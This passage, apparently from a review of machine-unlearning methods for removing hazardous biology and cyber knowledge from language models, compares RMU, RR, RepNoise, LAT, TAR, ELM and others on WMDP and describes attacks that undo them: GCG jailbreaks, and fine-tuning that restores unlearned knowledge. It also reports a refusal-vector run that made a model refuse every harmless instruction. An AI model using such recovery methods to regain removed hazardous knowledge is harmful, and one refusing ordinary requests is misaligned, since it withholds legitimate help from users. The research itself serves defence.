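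This account also explains why RMU resists greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated jailbreak that appends a string of tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to improve the string. If the activation is c·u whatever the prompt contains, changing a token has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient provides almost no information about which tokens to try. Li and colleagues tested GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It broke the base Yi-34B model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model still wrote gibberish after 2,500.

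Two prompts are very little evidence, and a missing gradient stops only attacks that need it. Any knowledge stored in the 29 untouched layers of Zephyr-7B is still there. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP-Cyber accuracy came back. (They ran this test with CUT.)

### Choosing the layer and the scale

A larger c lowers the forget score further and faster, but it also lowers MMLU. Dang and colleagues found that the right value depends on the layer, because activations get longer as they pass through the model. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on Zephyr-7B at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on the forget data started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and training did not change their length.

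Later layers are also harder to disrupt. Dang and colleagues added noise to an early activation and measured the relative change in each later layer's output. The change was smaller in deeper layers, so a later target layer should need a larger change to its activations.

Their variant, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with a multiple of the base activation's own norm:

target = β × ‖h₀‖ × u

With β = 5, Adaptive RMU worked at most layers. At layer 7, it lowered the Bio score by 5.1 points more than the paper's run of ordinary RMU, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points more. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a stronger setting. Users must still tune β by hand, although one value can work for many layers.

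The settings vary greatly between models. Li and colleagues used c = 300 for both Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but applied the loss at layer 15 in Yi and layer 7 in Mixtral. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately tuned the target layer, the layers to update, the weights within those layers and the scale. Two papers can therefore report quite different results for "RMU" on the same base model without either having made a mistake.

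### What the direction does besides unlearning

RMU replaces an activation with a fixed vector. A gentler option is to add a vector to the original activation, as in a random-steering variant described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used this additive form to test whether the direction matters:

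target = h₀ + c × v

For v, they used either a random vector or one that represents a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. To find a concept vector, they trained a simple classifier to separate the base model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then used the classifier's weights as the direction. They kept the usual forget and retain sets.

The concept vectors lowered WMDP accuracy about as well as random ones, but they also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks:

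| Model and vector | Behaviour measured | Base model | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, positive sentiment | Negative film reviews correctly labelled negative | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, French | Replies containing some French | 22% | 23% | 51% |
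| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusal | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |

The refusal result shows that MMLU can miss damage to a model. The Llama model refused every harmless instruction in the test, yet its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. Its average WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%.

It also shows that the subject detector is imprecise, because the trained shift affected everyday instructions that have nothing to do with virology or hacking. The retain loss protects instruction-format text only weakly, since Wikitext isn't made up of instructions.

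A random direction may leak just as much without producing a behaviour that anyone would think to test for. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues mostly found small side effects from random vectors, with one large exception. In one run on Mistral-7B, the model answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, compared with none for the base model. Another run with a random vector handled negative reviews normally, so the damage can evidently vary a lot between runs.

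They also proved that a direction chosen uniformly at random is very unlikely to resemble any given concept. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an absolute cosine similarity above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. RMU uses random vectors with only positive entries, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

The random vector has to stay fixed. When they drew a new one at every step, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, compared with 26.5% for a fixed vector. The squared distance explains this. If the vectors average to zero, then the average loss over many draws is:

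average of ‖h − (h₀ + c·v)‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + c²

This is smallest when h equals h₀, so the best response to constantly changing targets is to stay at the base model's activation.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding concept vectors while the model was running, without training it. The vectors changed its behaviour as expected, but WMDP and MMLU accuracy either both stayed the same or both fell. The selectivity of these methods therefore comes from training on two kinds of text, not from the vector alone.

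### RR and RepNoise

Representation rerouting (RR) comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They designed it to interrupt a model as it starts to produce harmful output, and researchers later applied it to WMDP. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives its loss in this form, with a and b as weights:

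total loss = a × ‖h − h₀‖² on benign text + b × max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀) on harmful text

The benign term is the same as RMU's retain loss. The harmful term starts at b, because h and h₀ are initially identical, and reaches zero once they are perpendicular. RR therefore pushes an activation away from its original direction without setting a destination or length, so different tokens can end up in different places.

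The RR loss constrains activations less than RMU's loss does. If a layer rotated all its harmful activations by 90 degrees in a consistent way, the RR loss would be zero, but the activations would contain as much information as before. The later layers couldn't use it in that form, although a little fine-tuning might teach them to. RMU's target leaves less information to recover at the chosen layer because the target is the same activation for every token.

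RR also depends heavily on its retain data. An ablation in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* left the refusal examples out of this data, which made the model relatively more robust to attack but less capable.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise to defend against people who download a model and fine-tune it for harmful purposes. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. This is meant to reduce the mutual information between the activations and the text, which is how much one reveals about the other. If the mutual information were zero, nobody could tell from the activations which harmful text had produced them, and fine-tuning would have no information about the text to use at those layers.

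According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), RMU scrambles activations at one layer, while RepNoise works through the model layer by layer. Knowledge should be harder to recover after RepNoise, since no intact upper layers remain that could function again if given usable input. But the protection is meant for attacks that use data similar to the defender's own. The survey also reports that defences of this kind generally weaken as the share of harmful examples in the attacker's data grows.

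### LAT: unlearning under perturbation

Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to anticipate recovery during the unlearning itself. It consists of two optimizations, one inside the other:

1. The inner optimization holds the weights fixed and searches for a small vector δ to add to the activations on forget text. It picks the δ that best restores the unwanted knowledge, with a limit on δ's length.
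2. The outer optimization leaves δ in place and adjusts the weights so that the model fails on the forget text anyway. A retain loss protects other text as usual.

Training repeats these steps with a new δ each time. LAT is added to an unlearning method such as RMU or gradient ascent, which supplies the outer loss. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied LAT to jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and unlearning.

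Perturbing activations has an advantage over training on a list of known jailbreaks because every jailbreak prompt works by changing the model's activations. Training against all changes up to a certain size therefore covers many prompts that nobody has thought of. In experiments, LAT somewhat improved robustness to types of attack that were absent from training.

The same breadth can make LAT damage harmless abilities. The limit on δ defines a ball around each hazardous activation, and the model has to fail everywhere inside it. Suppose the limit is 5 and the activation for a question from an introductory virology course lies at a distance of 4 from a hazardous one. The outer loss then trains the model to fail at that activation too. Only the retain loss counteracts this, and Wikitext has few examples from that region. The ball also includes activations that no prompt could produce, so the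 model loses some ability in order to defend against impossible attacks.

Training can also become unstable. The LAT experiments needed ordinary supervised fine-tuning mixed in and special handling of invalid numerical values to keep training stable.

### TAR: training against simulated fine-tuning

LAT simulates an attacker who changes activations, while TAR (tampering attack resistance) simulates one who changes the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presents TAR as a method for models that anyone can download.

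TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, using a method they called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token in the vocabulary and trains the model's activations on forget text to line up with those vectors:

forget loss = 1 − |cosine similarity of h and the token's random vector|

At every layer, the activation for "virus" moves toward one random direction and the activation for "cell" toward another. These activations can still reveal which token is present, but ideally nothing about its context. A standard next-token loss on retain text preserves the model's other capabilities.

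The adversarial stage then repeats a loop 750 times:

1. Starting from the current weights, fine-tune the model on forget text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, measure how well the attack is being resisted, using forget text that the simulated attacker hasn't seen.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would fare worse.
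4. In the same update, apply a retain loss that combines next-token prediction with ‖h − h₀‖². Here h₀ comes from the Random Mapping model.

Step 3 would normally require calculating how each starting weight affects the result of 64 rounds of training, which would take far too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues approximated this by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original weights as if it had been computed there.

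The choice of resistance measure mattered. Training the model to maximize the attacker's prediction loss taught it to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model gives every possible token the same probability, worked better. Entropy eventually stayed high through the whole simulated attack. In one test on biology text, a real attacker's prediction loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about one in 1,100.

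A model with such a high loss on biology papers has lost general language ability as well as hazardous facts, because predicting these papers mostly requires grammar and common words. TAR has to block this ability on biology text, since an attacker could otherwise use it as a starting point, but the retain loss has to preserve it for every other subject. These goals conflict. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance from 1 to 4, MMLU accuracy fell from 62.5% to 54.9%.

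TAR's adversarial stage lowers the ordinary forget score only slightly. Random Mapping alone brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct's Bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, and full TAR brought it to 24.0%. After fine-tuning attacks, the average score was 59.4% with Random Mapping alone and 31.3% with full TAR. A standard WMDP comparison therefore reflects the drawbacks of the adversarial stage but almost none of its benefit.

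That benefit also depends on which attacks the developers simulate. One real attack, which fine-tuned the model on harmless text and then on biology, restored the Bio score to 63.9% when TAR's training had not included such attacks, but only to 24.7% when it had. The final version still failed against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains a small number of added weights.

### What to expect on WMDP and in neighbouring subjects

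If training succeeds, these methods should produce the following behaviour:

| Method | Likely reply to a hazardous question | Likely letter probabilities | Where utility should suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Gibberish | Almost the same for every question | Subjects that share the forget text's vocabulary |
| RR | A reply that breaks down | Disrupted, possibly with some trace of the right answer | Neighbouring subjects, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
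| RepNoise | Gibberish | Unrelated to the question | Neighbouring subjects |
| RMU with LAT | Gibberish, even under many jailbreaks | Similar to RMU's | A wider band of neighbouring subjects |
| TAR | Random tokens | Nearly equal | The whole surrounding field, then general ability |

None of these losses specifically penalizes the correct answer, whereas ELM's target can. Scores should therefore level off near 25% rather than fall clearly below it.

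Early results for RMU show the predicted damage to nearby subjects. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, almost exactly chance. That loss is proportionally at least as large as the one on WMDP-Bio, the hazardous material RMU was meant to remove, where the model lost 84% of its above-chance score. Accuracy on computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%, while college biology lost only 4.9 points and college computer science 1.0.

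The pattern also appears with non-hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of MMLU's international law and professional law subjects from Zephyr-7B, with law textbooks as the forget text. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Losses in neighbouring subjects were smaller in two similar experiments. Econometrics fell 4.4 points when the target was economics, and mathematics fell 5.4 points when it was physics. The damage seems to depend on how much language the two subjects share.

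TAR should do the most harm to ordinary biology, because it trains the model to resist learning almost any kind of biology. Tamirisa and colleagues trained its simulated attackers on cell biology passages and a general collection of biology questions and answers, and kept the bioweapons papers for testing. Their MMLU figures exclude the subjects related to each hazardous field, so they don't measure how much ordinary biology the model lost.

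## Results reported by the methods' own authors

Most published WMDP scores come from papers that introduce an unlearning method, and in nearly all of them the new method outperforms those it is compared with. The earliest of these papers also introduced WMDP.

### The first comparison

In March 2024, Li and colleagues compared CUT, the predecessor of RMU, with three older methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on random answers and ordinary training on harmless text. SCRUB alternates between training the model's outputs to differ from those of a frozen copy of the base model on forget text and training them to match on retain text. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter more for forget text than for retain text.

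| Zephyr-7B | Bio | Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

CUT removed 89% of the model's above-chance score on Bio and all of it on Cyber, while MMLU fell by only 1.5 points. SCRUB came second on Bio, removing 55%, but MMLU fell by 6.6 points. LLMU removed only 15% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 1, the lowest possible.

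Because the older methods did so badly on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues didn't run them on other models. On Yi-34B, CUT lowered Bio from 76.3% to 30.9%, Cyber from 45.8% to 29.2%, and MMLU by 3.9 points. In the ICML version of the paper, RMU lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by only 2.0 points and left its MT-Bench score almost unchanged. With RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on Bio and 28.2% on Cyber, slightly higher than with CUT. The questions had changed between the two tests, however, so the difference doesn't show that RMU removes less knowledge.

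Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still inside the model after RMU. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to pick the right answer from the activations, using half the questions for training and half for testing. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, so a weighted sum of a layer's activations no longer reliably gives the answer. The knowledge could still be encoded in a more complicated way, and fine-tuning did restore the cybersecurity knowledge after CUT.

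### What neighbouring subjects lost

In the ICML abstract, Li and colleagues wrote that RMU maintains general capabilities "in areas such as biology and computer science". This holds for the college-level subjects on Zephyr-7B but not for the subjects closest to the forget set. The CUT results show the same pattern, with much more damage on the larger model:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B, before and after CUT | Yi-34B, before and after CUT |
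|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| All 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models ended up near chance on virology. Yi-34B also lost 64% of its above-chance score in computer security, compared with 34% for Zephyr-7B. The two computing subjects have only 100 questions each, so Zephyr's three-point loss in college computer science could be noise, but Yi's losses of 38 and 15 points are too large to be noise.

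The older methods left Zephyr-7B with 40% or 41% on virology, mainly because they had unlearned less. SSD lowered the score on virology, the harmless subject, by 12.0 points and the WMDP-Bio score by only 10.3. None of the four methods lowered the Bio score much without also lowering virology. The main tables of most later papers give a single MMLU figure, so they don't show whether virology fell too.

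### ELM, SimNPO, TAR and UNDO

Gandikota and colleagues trained ELM on 5,000 biology passages and 1,000 cybersecurity passages of up to 700 characters each. On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered Bio from 64.4% to 29.7% and Cyber from 44.3% to 27.2%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. RMU scored 30.5% on Bio, 27.3% on Cyber and 57.5% on MMLU. Each Bio score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so ELM and RMU perform about equally on this model. RepNoise matched ELM on Bio but left Cyber at 37.7% and lowered MMLU more, though this comparison doesn't test RepNoise's resistance to fine-tuning.

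ELM's advantage over RMU appears on Llama-3. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM reduced the Bio score to 32.2% and MMLU by 2.1 points, while RMU reduced Bio to 46.2% and MMLU by 7.2 points. RMU did even worse on the version without chat training, where MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1% and Bio was still 49.4%. Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, with Bio scores of about 33%, but tested no other method on those models.

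"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" also concludes that ELM writes more fluently about the erased subject than RMU and RepNoise do. Its perplexity figures, where lower means more fluent, support this only on Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM's replies had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 3.0 for RMU and 3.5 for RepNoise. But the RMU and RepNoise models had kept much of their knowledge and may have written normal replies for that reason, so the Llama comparison isn't a fair test of fluency.

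SimNPO kept less MMLU accuracy than RMU in Fan, Liu and colleagues' own test, an exception to the usual pattern of the new method winning. They aimed to improve on NPO, so they could report this without weakening their main claim. I would still give it more weight than most self-reported results, since they had no reason to make RMU look good.

Tamirisa and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for TAR and trained a separate model for each field, including chemistry. They left subjects related to each field out of MMLU, so the base model's MMLU score varies by field.

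| Field | Method | WMDP before and after | MMLU before and after | WMDP after fine-tuning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 70.5 → 31.2 | 67.3 → 65.8 | 57.7 |
| Biology | TAR | 70.5 → 24.0 | 67.3 → 54.9 | 31.3 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 46.4 → 29.5 | 68.2 → 66.8 | 39.9 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 46.4 → 26.3 | 68.2 → 55.8 | 29.5 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 47.8 → 27.5 | 68.2 → 67.6 | 44.6 |
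| Chemistry | TAR | 47.8 → 29.2 | 68.2 → 57.9 | 27.6 |

On the ordinary forget score, TAR's gains don't justify its loss of 10 to 12 points on MMLU. It beats RMU by a few points in two fields and does slightly worse in chemistry. The reason to use TAR is its result in the last column, which averages 28 attacks. A developer who never releases the weights and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model would have little reason to accept the lower MMLU score.

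UNDO's results are hard to compare with any of these because Lee, Foote and colleagues used a much smaller base model, Gemma-2-2B, and rewritten training text. Either difference alone could change the forget score, so we can't tell from their comparisons whether UNDO would beat ELM or RMU on Zephyr-7B with the original text.

### Two proposals from November 2026

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, tried to protect the model's other abilities by restricting which changes training can make. Their method, UUE, leaves the base model's weights alone and inserts a square matrix after the MLP in several middle layers. It works in three steps:

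1. Run retain text through the model, record the MLP outputs, and find the directions that these outputs barely use.
2. For each forget passage, find the change to the activation that makes the original answer more likely, and take the negative of the resulting activation as the target.
3. Change the inserted matrix so that forget activations move toward their targets, but allow it to act only along the directions from step 1.

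Let N be the projection onto those little-used directions and E the change to the matrix, restricted so that E = EN. For a retain activation h, Nh is close to zero, so Eh = ENh is too, and the change barely affects retain text. But if a virology paper uses the same directions as a Wikipedia article, Nh is close to zero for both, and no permitted change can make the model forget the virology.

This may be why UUE forgets only moderately. Its low-rank variant, UUE-L, did slightly better on Zephyr-7B, lowering Bio from 64.5% to 35.8% and Cyber from 44.5% to 33.1%, while MMLU fell from 60.8% to 49.3%. When Wang and colleagues ran RMU, it scored 40.9% on Bio, 30.4% on Cyber and 42.4% on MMLU, so UUE-L did better on Bio and MMLU but worse on Cyber. Plain gradient ascent lowered Bio to 24.7%, but MMLU collapsed to 24.3%, as one would expect from its loss function.

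In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) proposed HGU, a method that starts from the model's false statements. They choose 512 prompts likely to make the model hallucinate, compare its replies with trusted documents, and mark the words the documents don't support. They find the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer that contribute most to those words and train a gate on each neuron to reduce its output. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on ordinary prompts close to the base model's.

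On Zephyr-7B, HGU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.4% to 24.8% and on WMDP-Cyber from 45.8% to 24.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. These are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less. Going by reported figures, this is the best result for this base model.

I'm not yet convinced by the HGU results. It isn't clear why turning down the neurons behind hallucinations, which are false, should remove correct answers to WMDP questions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing accurate content for removal takes a further signal, such as a policy. Their results table lists nine methods, from gradient ascent with a KL penalty to HGU, and each one beats the one above it on Bio, Cyber, chemistry and MMLU. This is odd because unlearning methods usually trade forgetting against utility, so I would expect at least a few reversals. They haven't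 released their code, which makes the result hard to check.

Another experiment used ordinary MMLU subjects as the knowledge to forget. HGU lowered Zephyr-7B's economics score from 60.2% to 14.2%, which is too far below chance to be bad luck over hundreds of questions. The model was probably still using some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

### The results side by side

Each arrow points from the base model's score to its score after unlearning. A dash means the comparison did not include that test.

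| Method | Base model | Bio | Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| CUT | Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 7.65 → 7.11 |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| RMU | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
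| ELM | Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 7.3 → 7.1 |
| ELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 |
| ELM | Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 8.1 → 7.9 |
| TAR (biology model) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.5 → 24.0 | – | 67.3 → 54.9 | – |
| TAR (cybersecurity model) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 46.4 → 26.3 | 68.2 → 55.8 | – |
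| UUE-L | Zephyr-7B | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 | – |
| UUE | Yi-34B | 75.3 → 45.2 | 49.7 → 27.4 | 72.6 → 71.0 | – |
| HGU | Zephyr-7B | 63.4 → 24.8 | 45.8 → 24.6 | 58.6 → 57.7 | – |

Apart from HGU, the table shows little progress on Zephyr-7B since March 2024. ELM is about level with RMU, and UUE-L is well behind RMU on both forgetting and MMLU. Some of UUE-L's MMLU loss may come from how Wang and colleagues measured it, since they describe their MMLU average as focusing on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. That choice of topics wouldn't explain UUE-L's higher WMDP scores.

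The size of a drop also depends on the model's score before unlearning. ELM lowered Qwen2.5-32B's Bio score by 50 points and Zephyr-7B's by 35, but those drops are similar as a share of each model's original above-chance score, at 86% and 88%.

### The same baseline with different scores

RMU appears as a baseline in all of the later papers in the table. How well it did depended heavily on who ran it:

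| Base model | Who ran RMU | Bio | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Li and colleagues | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Gandikota and colleagues | 64.4 → 30.5 | 44.3 → 27.3 | 58.5 → 57.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | 63.4 → 30.4 | 45.8 → 27.1 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tamirisa and colleagues (biology model) | 70.5 → 31.2 | – | 67.3 → 65.8 |
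| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gandikota and colleagues | 71.3 → 46.2 | 46.7 → 31.9 | 63.7 → 56.5 |
| Yi-34B | Li and colleagues | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Yi-34B | Wang and colleagues | 75.3 → 51.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM's Bio score of 32.2% is 14 points better than RMU's in Gandikota and colleagues' run and one point worse than RMU's in Tamirisa and colleagues' run. Tamirisa and colleagues had an easier task because they unlearned one field at a time. But in Gandikota and colleagues' run, RMU both removed less knowledge and damaged the model more. This suggests poor settings, because a different trade-off between the two would have improved one score at the expense of the other.

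For Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues report the same figures as Li and colleagues, except for RMU's Bio score, which they give as 51.2% instead of 30.7%. UUE scored 45.2%, so it beats RMU at forgetting biology on this model only if the 51.2% figure is right.

The Bio and Cyber columns are probably swapped in their Llama-3-8B-Instruct results, which give the base model 47.2% on Bio and 70.8% on Cyber, the reverse of what other groups found. If so, RMU lowered Bio from 70.8% to 28.3% but Cyber only from 47.2% to 46.9%. That would make the RMU baseline a failed run, and outperforming it would show very little.

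Results for other baselines vary just as much. LLMU removed almost no hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B in the first comparison. Tamirisa and colleagues used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got 29.9% on Bio with a 1.8-point drop in MMLU, which is about as good as RMU. With NPO on Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues got 48.2% on Bio and 44.0% on MMLU. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues added a KL penalty and got 32.7% on Bio and 55.0% on MMLU.

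### Who tuned what

A method's inventors know which of its settings matter and have a reason to keep looking for better ones. Wang and colleagues tuned UUE by grid search, trying every combination from a list of values. For the baselines, they used the settings from the original papers or code when these were available, and searched only when they weren't. Published settings are chosen for particular models, so they could easily fail on others. RMU's scale c, for example, is over 40 times larger for Yi-34B than for Zephyr-7B.

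Li and colleagues put more effort into their baselines, trying 36 combinations of settings each for LLMU and SSD. For CUT, they searched every layer from the third onward, five training lengths and five retain weights. The retain weights they settled on, 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B, weren't among those five, so they must have kept adjusting after the search. SCRUB was at a disadvantage because, as they pointed out, earlier work had found that it does poorly without most of the relevant training data, and nobody has that data for WMDP.

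Some groups copy published baseline scores instead of rerunning the baseline. In their experiment with MMLU subjects, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues report the same figures for the base model and RMU as Li and colleagues had published. Copying can be fairer to the older method, because its inventors tuned it, but the gap between the two methods' scores may then partly reflect differences in training data, software and evaluation.

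Searching many settings also produces low scores by luck if researchers choose the best setting using the same questions they report scores on. If 36 settings all left a model guessing at random on WMDP-Bio, their scores would average 25% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the lowest would typically be about 22.4%. Several of the gaps between methods in these papers are smaller than this 2.6-point difference.

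When one group runs eight or twelve methods on a single base model, the methods share a starting point, but they may still be unevenly tuned. Some of the base models are also old. The 2024 papers used models from 2023 and 2024, but both November 2026 papers still used Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Their results are therefore little evidence of how much a 2026 model would lose if a developer tried to remove the same knowledge from it.

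## Controlled comparisons of many methods on one model

A fair comparison needs one group to run every method on the same base model with the same text. Two groups have done this for biology, both using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, and Fan, Wang and colleagues tested twelve. The comparisons for cybersecurity are smaller and use other models.

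### Eight methods and one composite score

Che and colleagues created a set of unlearned models, mainly to test how easily attackers can bring unlearned knowledge back. They trained on 1,600 passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikitext, each at most 512 tokens long. For each method they saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints, and they released all 64 resulting models. They tuned each method so that unlearning progressed gradually across the checkpoints and ended with a high score.

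Seven of the methods were GradDiff, RMU, RMU with LAT, RepNoise, ELM, RR and TAR. The eighth, PullBack and proJect (PB&J), searches for projections of the activations that degrade the model's performance on forget text as much as possible while barely changing its outputs on retain text.

Che and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, MT-Bench and AGIEval, which is a set of multiple-choice questions from admission and qualification exams. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing MT-Bench grades by ten. The table shows the results for each method's best checkpoint, and the last column gives the score recalculated with MMLU as the only utility test.

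| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Score | Score with MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
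| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

The score subtracts the utility a model lost from the WMDP accuracy it lost:

score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in utility) / (base WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

utility = ¼ × MMLU + ¼ × AGIEval + ½ × MT-Bench

The base model scores 0 by definition. A model that falls exactly to chance on WMDP and loses no utility scores 1. MT-Bench has twice the weight of the other tests because it is the only one that measures fluency.

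For RMU, the calculation goes like this:

1. The base model's utility is ¼ × 0.64 + ¼ × 0.41 + ½ × 0.78 = 0.6525.
2. RMU's utility is ¼ × 0.59 + ¼ × 0.42 + ½ × 0.68 = 0.5925, a drop of 0.06.
3. WMDP accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop of 0.44.
4. The score is (0.44 − 0.06) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.84.

GradDiff forgets slightly more than RMU, with a drop of 0.45, but its utility falls by 0.3775. That gives a score of about 0.16, while the published figure is 0.17, presumably because of rounding. MT-Bench accounts for 0.325, or 86%, of the utility loss.

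If MMLU were the only utility test, GradDiff's loss would be 0.12 and its score would be (0.45 − 0.12) / 0.45 = 0.73. The ranking would hardly change, but GradDiff would look only slightly worse than RMU with LAT. Yet the GradDiff model can barely write, with an MT-Bench grade of 0.13 when the lowest possible is 0.10. A paper that reports only WMDP and MMLU could easily present such a model as a moderate success.

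Tamirisa and colleagues published no MT-Bench grade for TAR, but their MMLU figures suggested that the model lost some general knowledge and was still usable. Che and colleagues ran a lighter version, with 200 training steps against simulated attacks of 16 steps each, compared with 750 and 64 in the original. Even so, their model scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They also read outputs from the GradDiff and TAR models and found that both often lacked basic fluency.

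### How far to trust the ranking

None of GradDiff's eight checkpoints scored above 0.17, even though choosing the best of eight should help a method that uses gradient ascent, which can pass through a good state before it collapses. GradDiff could still have briefly reached a good state between checkpoints. Che and colleagues also used harsh settings, giving GradDiff's forget loss a coefficient of 14. If the retain loss had a weight of 1, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.07, whereas Fan and colleagues searched values from 1 to 5.

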